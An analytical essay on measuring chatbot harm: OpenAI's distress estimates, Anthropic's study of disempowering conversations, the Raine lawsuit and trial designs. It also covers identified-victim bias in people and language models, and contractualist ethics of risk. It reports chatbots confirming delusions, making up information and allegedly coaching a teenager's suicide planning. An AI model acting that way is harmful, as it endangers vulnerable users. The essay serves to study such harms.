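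A bigger difficulty is finding two groups that are alike. Lonely people may use companion chatbots more than others, and may also be more prone to psychosis. If the users' loneliness alone made them 1.5 times as likely to develop psychosis, a researcher who ignored it would wrongly attribute 1,000 excess cases to a chatbot that had harmed nobody. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

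This matters most for small effects. The 100 deaths among the invented chatbot's users, added to 800,000 others, give a relative risk of 1.000125. A slight difference in age between users and non-users would hide that. Looking at one cause of death helps. If all 100 deaths were suicides, and about 9,000 users would have killed themselves anyway, based roughly on the world rate, the relative risk would be 1.011. Even that increase is about the size of ordinary chance variation from one year to the next.

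### OpenAI's weekly estimates

AI companies can see how people use their products, and two of them have published rates for troubling conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the last two rates amount to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. Adding the groups together would count some users more than once.

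OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and then searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. It warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot, and that its detection system can't catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms.

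Even a very low rate of false alarms can distort an estimate. If 0.05% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users, the same share that OpenAI reports. About 240,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false alarms, and the system would miss 80,000 real cases. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't correct for these errors.

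Signs of distress are also common among people who have never used a chatbot. Platformer cites National Alliance on Mental Illness figures showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year and includes thoughts without a plan, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.15% a week. Still, it shows that a service with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on anyone.

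The next step toward counting harm is to find out how often ChatGPT answers such people badly. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the rate before or after the update. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million people received one response that mattered, about 42,000 people a week would still get a poor one. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, about 4,200 would. OpenAI also found that the updated model met its standards in 91% of its test conversations about suicide, but it chose those conversations because they were difficult, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a poor response is also uncertain.

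More recent figures mostly cover how many people use ChatGPT and for how long. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the October 2025 rates still held, at least 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and at least 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The models and the users have both changed since then, so the true numbers could be quite different.

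In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the danger lies mainly in very long sessions, the average is nearly irrelevant and the 2% figure would be the better measure of exposure. That figure allows for up to 20,000 heavy users in every million teenagers.

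### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has tried to measure something closer to harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot could disempower its users. It could distort their beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments with its own, or lead them to act against their values.

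The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. One Claude model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe." Confirming a user's delusion or making up information counted as severe potential for distorting reality. Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

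These are rates of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted out of character. For example, some users sent a message Claude wrote for them, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and for distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found none for value judgments.

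Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it, and others never realize that anything went wrong. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably, so a company that waited for complaints would not learn of these cases.

Errors in the ratings could instead make the figures too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human ones. But one step separates "moderate" from "severe," and moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model had rated even a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes.

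OpenAI's rates are shares of users in a week, while Anthropic's are shares of conversations, so the two aren't directly comparable. If each conversation had an independent 1-in-1,300 chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs, someone who has 20 conversations a week would have a 1.5% chance of at least one such conversation that week. But these conversations probably cluster among a few vulnerable people, which would make the share of users affected much smaller and the harm to each of them greater.

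Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The same arithmetic gives 48,000 a day with signs of an actual distortion. Both estimates depend on people using that chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the conversations in the study were about software development. Less than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mostly for personal advice would probably have higher rates.

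Even a perfect count of these conversations would not measure how many people Claude harmed. Many users arrived with a suspicion or theory and asked Claude to confirm it. Some would have found confirmation elsewhere, on an internet forum or from a friend, and the conversations can't show how many.

### One named death and a weekly rate

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August. According to the lawsuit, as described in Fortune (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and over months and thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant." The family alleges that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death.

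A week after the family sued, OpenAI previewed 120 days of work on safeguards, including passing conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Fortune reported that Adam's father testified before senators in September. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation the same month into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers. OpenAI published its weekly rates at the end of October. It may have planned some of this before the lawsuit, but the public learned about one boy before it learned that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT.

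Adam's messages still exist, so a court can examine what ChatGPT wrote to him and judge whether he would have lived without it. But how often such cases occur can't be worked out from his messages. The rate indicates how many users may be in danger, without showing what ChatGPT did to them. Even the two together don't give a death toll, because one known case among 1.2 million people a week is compatible with ChatGPT having caused a handful of deaths or thousands, and also with it having prevented more deaths than it caused.

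Collecting more named cases would not solve this, because incident reports don't show how common a harm is. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 publicly reported incidents, and some of the reports left it unclear whether anyone had been hurt. In one, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. The researchers couldn't tell whether this had been the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst case and coded it as a harm.

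### How to find out what a chatbot causes

To learn how many people a chatbot harms, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without it. The most reliable method is a randomized trial. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. Because chance decides who gets the safeguard, both halves will include nearly the same number of lonely or ill people.

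Break reminders would have been a good candidate for a randomized trial. In March 2025, OpenAI and an MIT laboratory published a study with troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users, which gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, some of their colleagues objected that the study had too few participants and lacked rigor, and the idea made no progress for months. A trial that gave the reminders to a random half of heavy users could have addressed that objection.

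Deaths caused by the invented chatbot are so rare that even a trial on all its users would probably fail to detect them. Suppose the operator gives half of the users a safeguard that removes the whole risk. This would prevent 50 deaths in that half, but chance alone typically makes total deaths in two groups of 50 million differ by about 900.

A trial on the people most at risk could work much better. Suppose all 100 deaths occur among 150,000 users whom the chatbot has flagged as suicidal, and that 300 of these users would die within the year anyway. If half of the users got the safeguard, about 150 people in that half would die, compared with about 200 in the other half. Chance typically moves this difference of 50 by about 19, so the trial would detect the effect roughly three times in four.

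Such a trial raises an ethical problem because the company would be withholding protection from suicidal people. If the company already has good reason to think the safeguard works, it should give everyone that protection. The case for a trial is stronger when nobody knows which of two versions is safer, as often happens when a company replaces one model with another.

If a company releases a new model in some regions a few months before others, researchers can estimate its effect without randomly assigning individuals, by comparing how emergency visits change in the two groups of regions. Suppose monthly visits rise from 1,000 to 1,080 where the model is available and from 1,000 to 1,030 where it isn't yet. The best estimate of the model's effect is 50 extra visits a month, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This assumption is more believable if the company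 chooses the order of the regions at random.

Without such a comparison, even a clear change is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the conversations that users chose to rate, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They could not tell whether the models caused the increase, because the users, their trust in AI and their reasons for leaving a rating may also have changed.

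All these methods also require knowing what happened to people after they closed the app. The company has the conversations, while hospitals and death registries record the outcomes. Researchers could link the two sets of records, ideally with users' consent and in a secure system that neither the company nor the hospital can search freely. Users have good reason to be wary, since few kinds of data are more sensitive than a person's conversations about suicide combined with their medical records.

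Linked records combined with a randomized trial would allow a fairly direct count of the extra deaths. The records alone would not show what caused the deaths, because people who confide in a chatbot may already be at greater risk. In the trial on flagged users, the records would show about 50 more deaths in the half without the safeguard, but not which 50 of the 200 people who died there would have lived with it.

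## How strongly people and language models favour identified victims

Many psychologists have thought that people give more help to a particular person than to people who appear only as a number. They call this the identifiable victim effect. Researchers have tried to measure it since the 1990s and have recently repeated the same experiments on language models.

Most of these studies compare the average donation in two groups. Cohen's d expresses the result in a form that allows comparison between studies:

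d = (average in group 1 − average in group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean a 56% chance that a random donor who saw an identified victim gave more than one who saw statistics. With no effect the chance would be 50%, and with a d of 0.8 it would be 71%.

### Four possible explanations

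Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) pointed out in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* that a child trapped in a well differs from a statistical victim in at least four ways. News reports describe her vividly. She is certain to die if nobody acts, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. She is the whole group at risk, while people who die on the roads are a tiny share of those who use them. People decide whether to help her after the accident, but they decide on a safety program before accidents happen.

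In their first study, Jenni and Loewenstein gave 127 students and shoppers pairs of scenarios, with each pair designed to isolate one of these differences. The pair for the share of the group at risk compared a program that would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on American roads with one that would save all 25 people who die each year at a single highway interchange. Eighty-six of the participants rated the importance of each scenario separately, with other questions in between.

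| Possible cause | Rated the version closer to an identified victim higher | Rated the other version higher | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certain death | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Large share of the group at risk | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Decision after the event | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Vividness made no significant difference, and people thought it slightly more important to act before the event than after it. The other 41 people saw each pair side by side. They only weakly preferred preventing certain deaths (11 people to 8), but they still preferred saving 25 out of 25 (21 to 3), so people seem to hold the latter preference knowingly.

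A second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, gave similar results. A footbridge that would save two pedestrians a year scored 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale when the two were among four deaths at one intersection than when they were among 1,700 in Pennsylvania, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding a trapped man's job, family and photograph to a news story did not make readers more willing to close a highway to protect him. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely an effect of proportions. They acknowledged, however, that in their first study a program that saved 25 out of 25 people may simply have sounded more effective.

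In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues describe a similar result from 1997. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000.

Proportions are easy to manipulate because whoever describes a risk chooses the group it is measured against. The invented chatbot's 100 deaths amount to one in a million of its users. If they all occur among the 150,000 users it has flagged as suicidal, they also amount to one in 1,500 of that group. People who respond to proportions would find the second description more alarming, although both describe the same deaths.

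### A victim whom nobody can name

Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportions were the whole explanation. To test identification by itself, they varied only whether the victim had already been determined. They revealed nothing about the victim, since a donor might respond to a name or an age.

In their laboratory study, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost their tokens in a draw. Those who kept their tokens could share them with a student who had lost theirs and was identified only by a number. Students who drew this number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12 (d ≈ 0.59).

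Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate part of a $5 payment to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and told readers either that the charity had already chosen one or that it would choose one. Neither group learned which family would benefit. People gave $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a d of about 0.26.

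If this result is right, people would care more about the people the Southaven turbines killed last year than about those they will kill next year, even though nobody can name anyone in either group. But the evidence is not very strong. The laboratory study assigned whole groups of up to ten students to the same condition, so anything unusual about one session could have affected several donations. The field study's result was only just statistically significant.

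### Rokia and the millions

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.9.

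Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. These participants gave the statistical victims $1.26, about as much as people who had not read the lesson, but they gave Rokia only $1.36. The lesson made people more consistent almost entirely by making them less generous to the girl.

Small and colleagues tested whether readers might have taken the lesson as a hint to give less to individuals. They described the same bias to 99 people, either as giving "more" to specific people or as giving "less" to statistical ones, and the wording made no significant difference. In a third study, of 159 people, they put the statistics in the same letter as Rokia's picture. Donations to her fell by 40%, from $2.38 to $1.43.

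In the fourth study, 165 people did a short exercise instead of receiving a lesson before they read the letter. Some did simple calculations, while others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby." The first group gave less to Rokia than the second, but the exercise had no effect on giving to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues inferred that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy for one person but can't easily create sympathy for statistical victims.

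The researchers were careful about what they called a bias, because no amount is the correct one to give to a starving child. The experiments show that people were inconsistent, but not that they gave Rokia too much or the others too little. Some philosophers defend a preference for identified people on moral grounds, but whether the preference is justified is a separate question from how strong it is.

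### Larger studies find much less

The early experiments were small. The first Rokia study had about 30 people in each of its four groups. With groups that small, a difference between two of them is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.5. If the true effect were 0.2, most studies of this size would find no significant difference, and those that did would overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.5. If journals mainly publish significant results, their readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

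Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis, which combined 41 effects from 22 experiments, found an average correlation of only r = 0.05 (d of about 0.1) between identifying victims and helping them. The average correlation was about 0.10 (d of 0.2) for a single identified victim, and there was no reliable benefit for identified groups. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

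Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed these 41 effects with a method that corrects for the tendency to publish positive results. Majumder and colleagues report that the corrected correlation was practically zero (0.002). Maier and colleagues also published an analysis plan and then repeated the Rokia experiment with a new sample. They found no identifiable victim effect, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. The replication was not exact, because its participants made hypothetical donations and those in the original study gave away real dollars.

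Majumder and colleagues repeated another well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov (2005), in which Israeli students read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Giving names, ages and a picture had made the students more willing to pay for one child, but not for eight. The new study had 2,003 American participants online, and the researchers analyzed data from 1,835 after exclusions specified in advance. Identifying the children made no detectable difference for one child or for eight.

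Hypothetical money probably doesn't explain that failure, because Kogut and Ritov's original experiment also used it. But Majumder and colleagues let people give at most $5, while the students in the original experiment could name any sum. Average donations were around $3, and in one version about 36% of participants gave the maximum, so the cap may have hidden some differences. The study had eight versions with about 230 people in each, which is enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. Reliably detecting a d of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each of two groups.

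In these experiments, the average effect for a single identified victim is probably between zero and about 0.2 standard deviations. This is too small to explain why strangers sent $700,000 to Jessica McClure's family. Television covered her rescue for days, but it does not cover the deaths of statistical victims. The total may have depended more on how many people heard about her than on how much more each was willing to give.

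### One child or eight

The drug in Majumder and colleagues' study cost $500,000 whether it would save one child or eight. A dollar given to the group therefore did eight times as much good, yet people offered about the same amount in both cases. The study found no preference for identified victims, but people largely ignored how many victims there were.

*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tended to help less when the group in need was larger, a pattern called compassion fade. For AI harms, indifference to numbers could matter more than a preference for identified victims. Someone who reacts the same way to 100 deaths and to 10,000 can't rank two risks correctly, even if neither has an identifiable victim.

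### Stories about AI risks

The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of whether identified victims make people more worried about AI. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics.

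Reading any of the stories increased concern, but stories about an individual increased it by 0.06 points more than the other stories did (p = 0.016). That is a very small difference on an ordinary five- or seven-point rating scale. With nearly 1,800 participants, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

The post's text reports that readers found the stories about individuals more vivid and that this explained their greater concern, but a figure caption describes those stories as less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because in the analysis, statistical stories led to less concern by way of vividness. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, vividness would have had to make readers less worried. The researchers measured vividness but did not vary it separately, so something else about the stories may have caused the difference in concern.

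The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was set in a hypothetical future, while the other stories came from news reports. A writer can invent an identified victim for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the presence of one in a story is not evidence that the risk is large.

### Sixteen language models

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of these experiments on 16 language models in March and April 2026. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, a model read that it had earned $5 for a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. On average, the models gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, an effect size (d) of 0.223.

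Raiyan describes the models' average effect as about twice the human effect for a single victim, citing d = 0.10 for humans. But that figure comes from Lee and Feeley, who reported it as a correlation, and a correlation of 0.10 is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. The models' average is therefore close to the human one before any correction for publication bias.

The average also hides large differences between models:

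| Model | Gift to identified victim | Gift to statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A negative d means that a model gave more to the statistical victims. Raiyan attributes these reversals to models that specialize in reasoning or had more advanced alignment training. The evidence is thin. Raiyan classifies only DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoning model, and the reversal for Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 are flagship models like GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they favored the identified victim.

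Raiyan also suggests that training models to please human raters strengthens the effect. The version of Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions had a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the version without that training. Results from a pair of smaller Llama models can't confirm this, because the trained version gave $5 every time and the untrained one often failed to answer in a usable format.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more even-handed. The models gave the following amounts under four kinds of instruction:

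| Instruction | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

General reasoning raised gifts to the identified victim by 26 cents and barely changed gifts to statistical victims. Raiyan proposes that each sympathetic step in a model's reasoning makes another more likely, but did not analyze the reasoning to check this. Reasoning about lives saved per dollar closed the gap, mostly by raising gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents. In the Rokia study, teaching people about the bias also closed the gap, but by reducing gifts to the girl.

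Raiyan gave the models a similar lesson. Gifts to the identified victim did not change, while gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap widened from 36 to 54 cents. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, in which people who read the lesson gave less to the child, though Raiyan presents it as a close match. Yet when asked directly, the models defined the identifiable victim effect correctly 94.5% of the time.

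The models also did not give more when more people needed help. With full personal descriptions, they gave $3.60 to a single victim and $3.59 to a group of eight. When Raiyan varied the number of people in need from one to three million, the average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38.

### What a five-dollar donation cannot show

People already use language models to judge harm, for example to rate the severity of AI incidents. If a bias of the size Raiyan found carried over to a five-level severity scale, the average gap of 27 cents, about 5% of the $5 range, would raise the rating of an identified victim's case by about a fifth of a level. Kimi K2.5 would raise it by almost a full level, while GPT-5.2 would rate it about half a level lower than a case described with statistics. The choice of model could then change which harms looked most serious.

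Raiyan did not test severity ratings, however, and donations are a poor substitute for them. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one person is hungry or three million are, so a model that gives less when more people are in need may be judging how much difference its money could make rather than how serious the disaster is. A model also loses nothing by giving away imaginary money. Two of the 16 models gave the full $5 every time in the basic experiment, so their donations can't show whether they distinguish between victims.

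Another problem is that in nine of the ten experiments, the instructions told the model it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer "as a person would." A model that favored Rokia under these instructions may have been imitating a human donor, and could behave differently as a grader. Rokia's story is also famous among psychologists, and the training data of models that can define the effect may have included the original experiment.

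The size of the effect also depends heavily on the scenario. In an experiment about paying for medical treatment, the average d was between 0.99 and 1.26, about five times the figure from the basic experiment. Language models therefore have no single level of bias that a user could correct for. Someone who wants a model to grade harms would have to test it on that task. They could give it pairs of reports that describe the same harm, once through a named victim and once as an estimate, and then vary the number of victims to see whether its ratings change accordingly.

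## Whether identified people have a stronger moral claim

A preference for identified victims may be only a habit of mind, or it may reflect something people owe one another. The most developed defense of the preference comes from contractualism, a moral theory the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

Under contractualism, an act is right only if it can be justified to every person it affects, meaning that no one could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. People may object only on their own behalf, for example because a principle would cause them to lose a leg. They can't object on behalf of a group, or because the act would lower total human well-being. In practice, one compares the strongest complaint that any single person has against each option, and chooses the option for which that complaint is weakest.

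*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells one of Scanlon's examples. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, would have to leave Jones there if enough people were watching. A contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, because no viewer suffers the combined annoyance of millions and so nobody can complain of it. Jones's complaint is stronger in every comparison.

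Jones's pain is certain, but most harm begins as a risk. Contractualists disagree about how to weigh the complaints of people exposed to a risk. Ex ante contractualists discount the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone a complaint one-thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists count in full the harm that someone will in fact suffer, even if nobody knows who that person will be. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of an article by the philosopher Johann Frick, as Rüger notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018).

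### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The government can produce only one of three possible vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Every child lives, with one leg paralyzed | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
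| Random | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy; about 1,000 die | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| Selective | 999,000 children stay healthy; 1,000 known children die because their genes make the vaccine useless | Death | Death |

On the ex ante view, the random vaccine is best and the selective one is worst. On the ex post view, the disabling vaccine is best and the other two are about equally bad, since children die with both. Frick thinks it is a mistake to treat those two alike, because with the random vaccine we know that someone will die but not who, whereas with the selective vaccine "there is someone whom we know will die."

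The main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child, Ann. Rüger illustrates it by giving full health a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. Ann's expected well-being is then:

Disabling vaccine: 8

Random vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the random vaccine, unless life with a paralyzed leg were almost exactly as good as full health. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. The government can therefore tell every family, including those whose child dies, that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. It couldn't say this to any family if it chose the disabling vaccine. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues similarly that if it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, it can also be fine to do so for a whole group.

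This reasoning seems to allow too much. A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for this reason. Frick replies that each step of a policy must be justifiable to everyone at the time. Once the researchers have chosen their subjects, those people are certain to be harmed and can object. By the same test, a company that learns in June which users its product is harming can't defend itself by pointing to the good prospects those users had in January.

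### One trapped miner

Frick also describes a miner, Gareth, who is trapped in a collapsed shaft and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners and cut each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Ex ante, Gareth can complain of nearly certain death, and each of the others only of an extra 2% risk. His complaint is about 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so he should be rescued.

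If a safety measure lowers the risk of death for each of n people by r, then:

Expected lives saved = n × r

Strength of each person's claim = r × (strength of a claim against certain death)

The number of people affects how many lives the safety measure saves, but not the strength of any single claim. If a million people worked at the mine, the measure would save 20,000 of them on average, but Gareth would still come first. One person facing certain death can therefore outweigh any number of statistical deaths, as long as the risk to each person is small.

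Frick doesn't accept this result for the million miners. He argues that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that a great loss of life can outweigh what we owe to Gareth. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the ex ante view explains many of our judgments about risk but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Rüger objects that a theory is too easy to defend if its supporters can bring in other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. Ex post contractualists could do the same. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) adds that the extra principle can't simply be to maximize well-being, because enough headaches would then outweigh a death. A principle that avoided this and still gave the right answer for the million miners would make the ex ante comparison unnecessary. Frick's concession also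 leaves it unclear how many statistical deaths it takes to outweigh Gareth's.

### Hostages in opaque boxes

In *Risking Life and Limb*, a chapter in a 2015 collection on identified and statistical lives, Otsuka rejects the preference for identified victims. He argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the chance that a particular person will. If it is certain that one of a million people will die, that death counts in full, even if no one knows whose it will be.

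Rüger tries to show that the ex ante view also fails by contractualism's own standards. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose which boxes he shoots at. If you refuse, he will kill them all. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass that stops bullets but cracks, and the debris will permanently disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, both kinds of contractualist must save her, because her death is far worse than any one person's disfigurement.

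Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being there. The expected well-being of each is:

Shooting at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

Shooting at the strong boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, so an ex ante contractualist must let one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm. With fewer than 20 strong boxes, the same reasoning would favor saving the person in the weak one. Rüger argues that this dependence on the number of hostages is the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid, since nobody's injury gets worse when there are more hostages.

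Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating." The number of hostages matters only because it changes each hostage's odds, so no one's complaint is added to another's. This makes the ex ante view consistent, but it doesn't explain why someone should die because the glass was made opaque.

Rüger makes the same point by changing the selective vaccine case. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but a computer failure destroys the list of their names. On the ex ante view, the government may now use the vaccine, because each child's risk of death is again only 0.1%. If a technician recovers the list, the government may no longer use the vaccine, even though the same children would die in both cases.

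Frick considers a similar case, in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive. He thinks the government can justify to each child its decision to use the vaccine, because there are limits to what it must spend on finding out more. An AI company could not use this defense if it could cheaply find out which users were in danger and chose not to.

### What the ex post view would forbid

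The ex post view has a different problem, because it seems to forbid many ordinary activities that are almost certain to hurt someone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts in their lifetime, so about ten of them will be. Losing an arm is much worse for one person than going without air travel is for another, so the ex post view seems to forbid aviation. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2012) argues more broadly that principles that truly avoid aggregation "would rule out all action" if applied to everyday risks.

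The answer can also depend on who makes the decision. Steuwer imagines polluted groundwater that will cost each of 40 million Californians a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but give each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state uses it, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die. If Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, uses it for its own population, the chance is slightly above 1%. Under the ex post view, it could therefore be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for every county to do so, even though each resident would face the same risk.

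Francis asks who has the strong complaint in such cases. Suppose Bill holds one ticket in a lottery with 100 million numbers and will die if his number comes up. It seems fine to let him run this risk if that prevents 99 million other people from breaking a finger. We accept similar risks to pedestrians when we drive someone with a broken finger to the hospital. Now suppose 99 million people each hold a ticket with a different number. It is 99% certain that one of them will die, so the ex post view requires us to stop the lottery instead of preventing the broken fingers. But Bill's risk hasn't changed, and nobody else's is greater than his.

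According to Francis, Otsuka answers that whoever dies will be a real person, and that this person has the complaint. Francis replies that if Bill is the one who will die, he should have had an equally strong complaint when he was the only person in the lottery.

Endörfer suggests that compensation can make the ex post view less restrictive. If everyone injured by falling aircraft parts were fully compensated, say with $500,000, they would no longer have a decisive complaint against aviation. On the ex ante view, it would be just as good to pay each of the ten million residents 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous. Ex ante contractualists can reply that most people dislike risk and would prefer compensation after an injury, but a large enough advance payment would still persuade them to give that up. Compensation helps the ex post view less when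 the harm is death, because nobody can compensate the victim.

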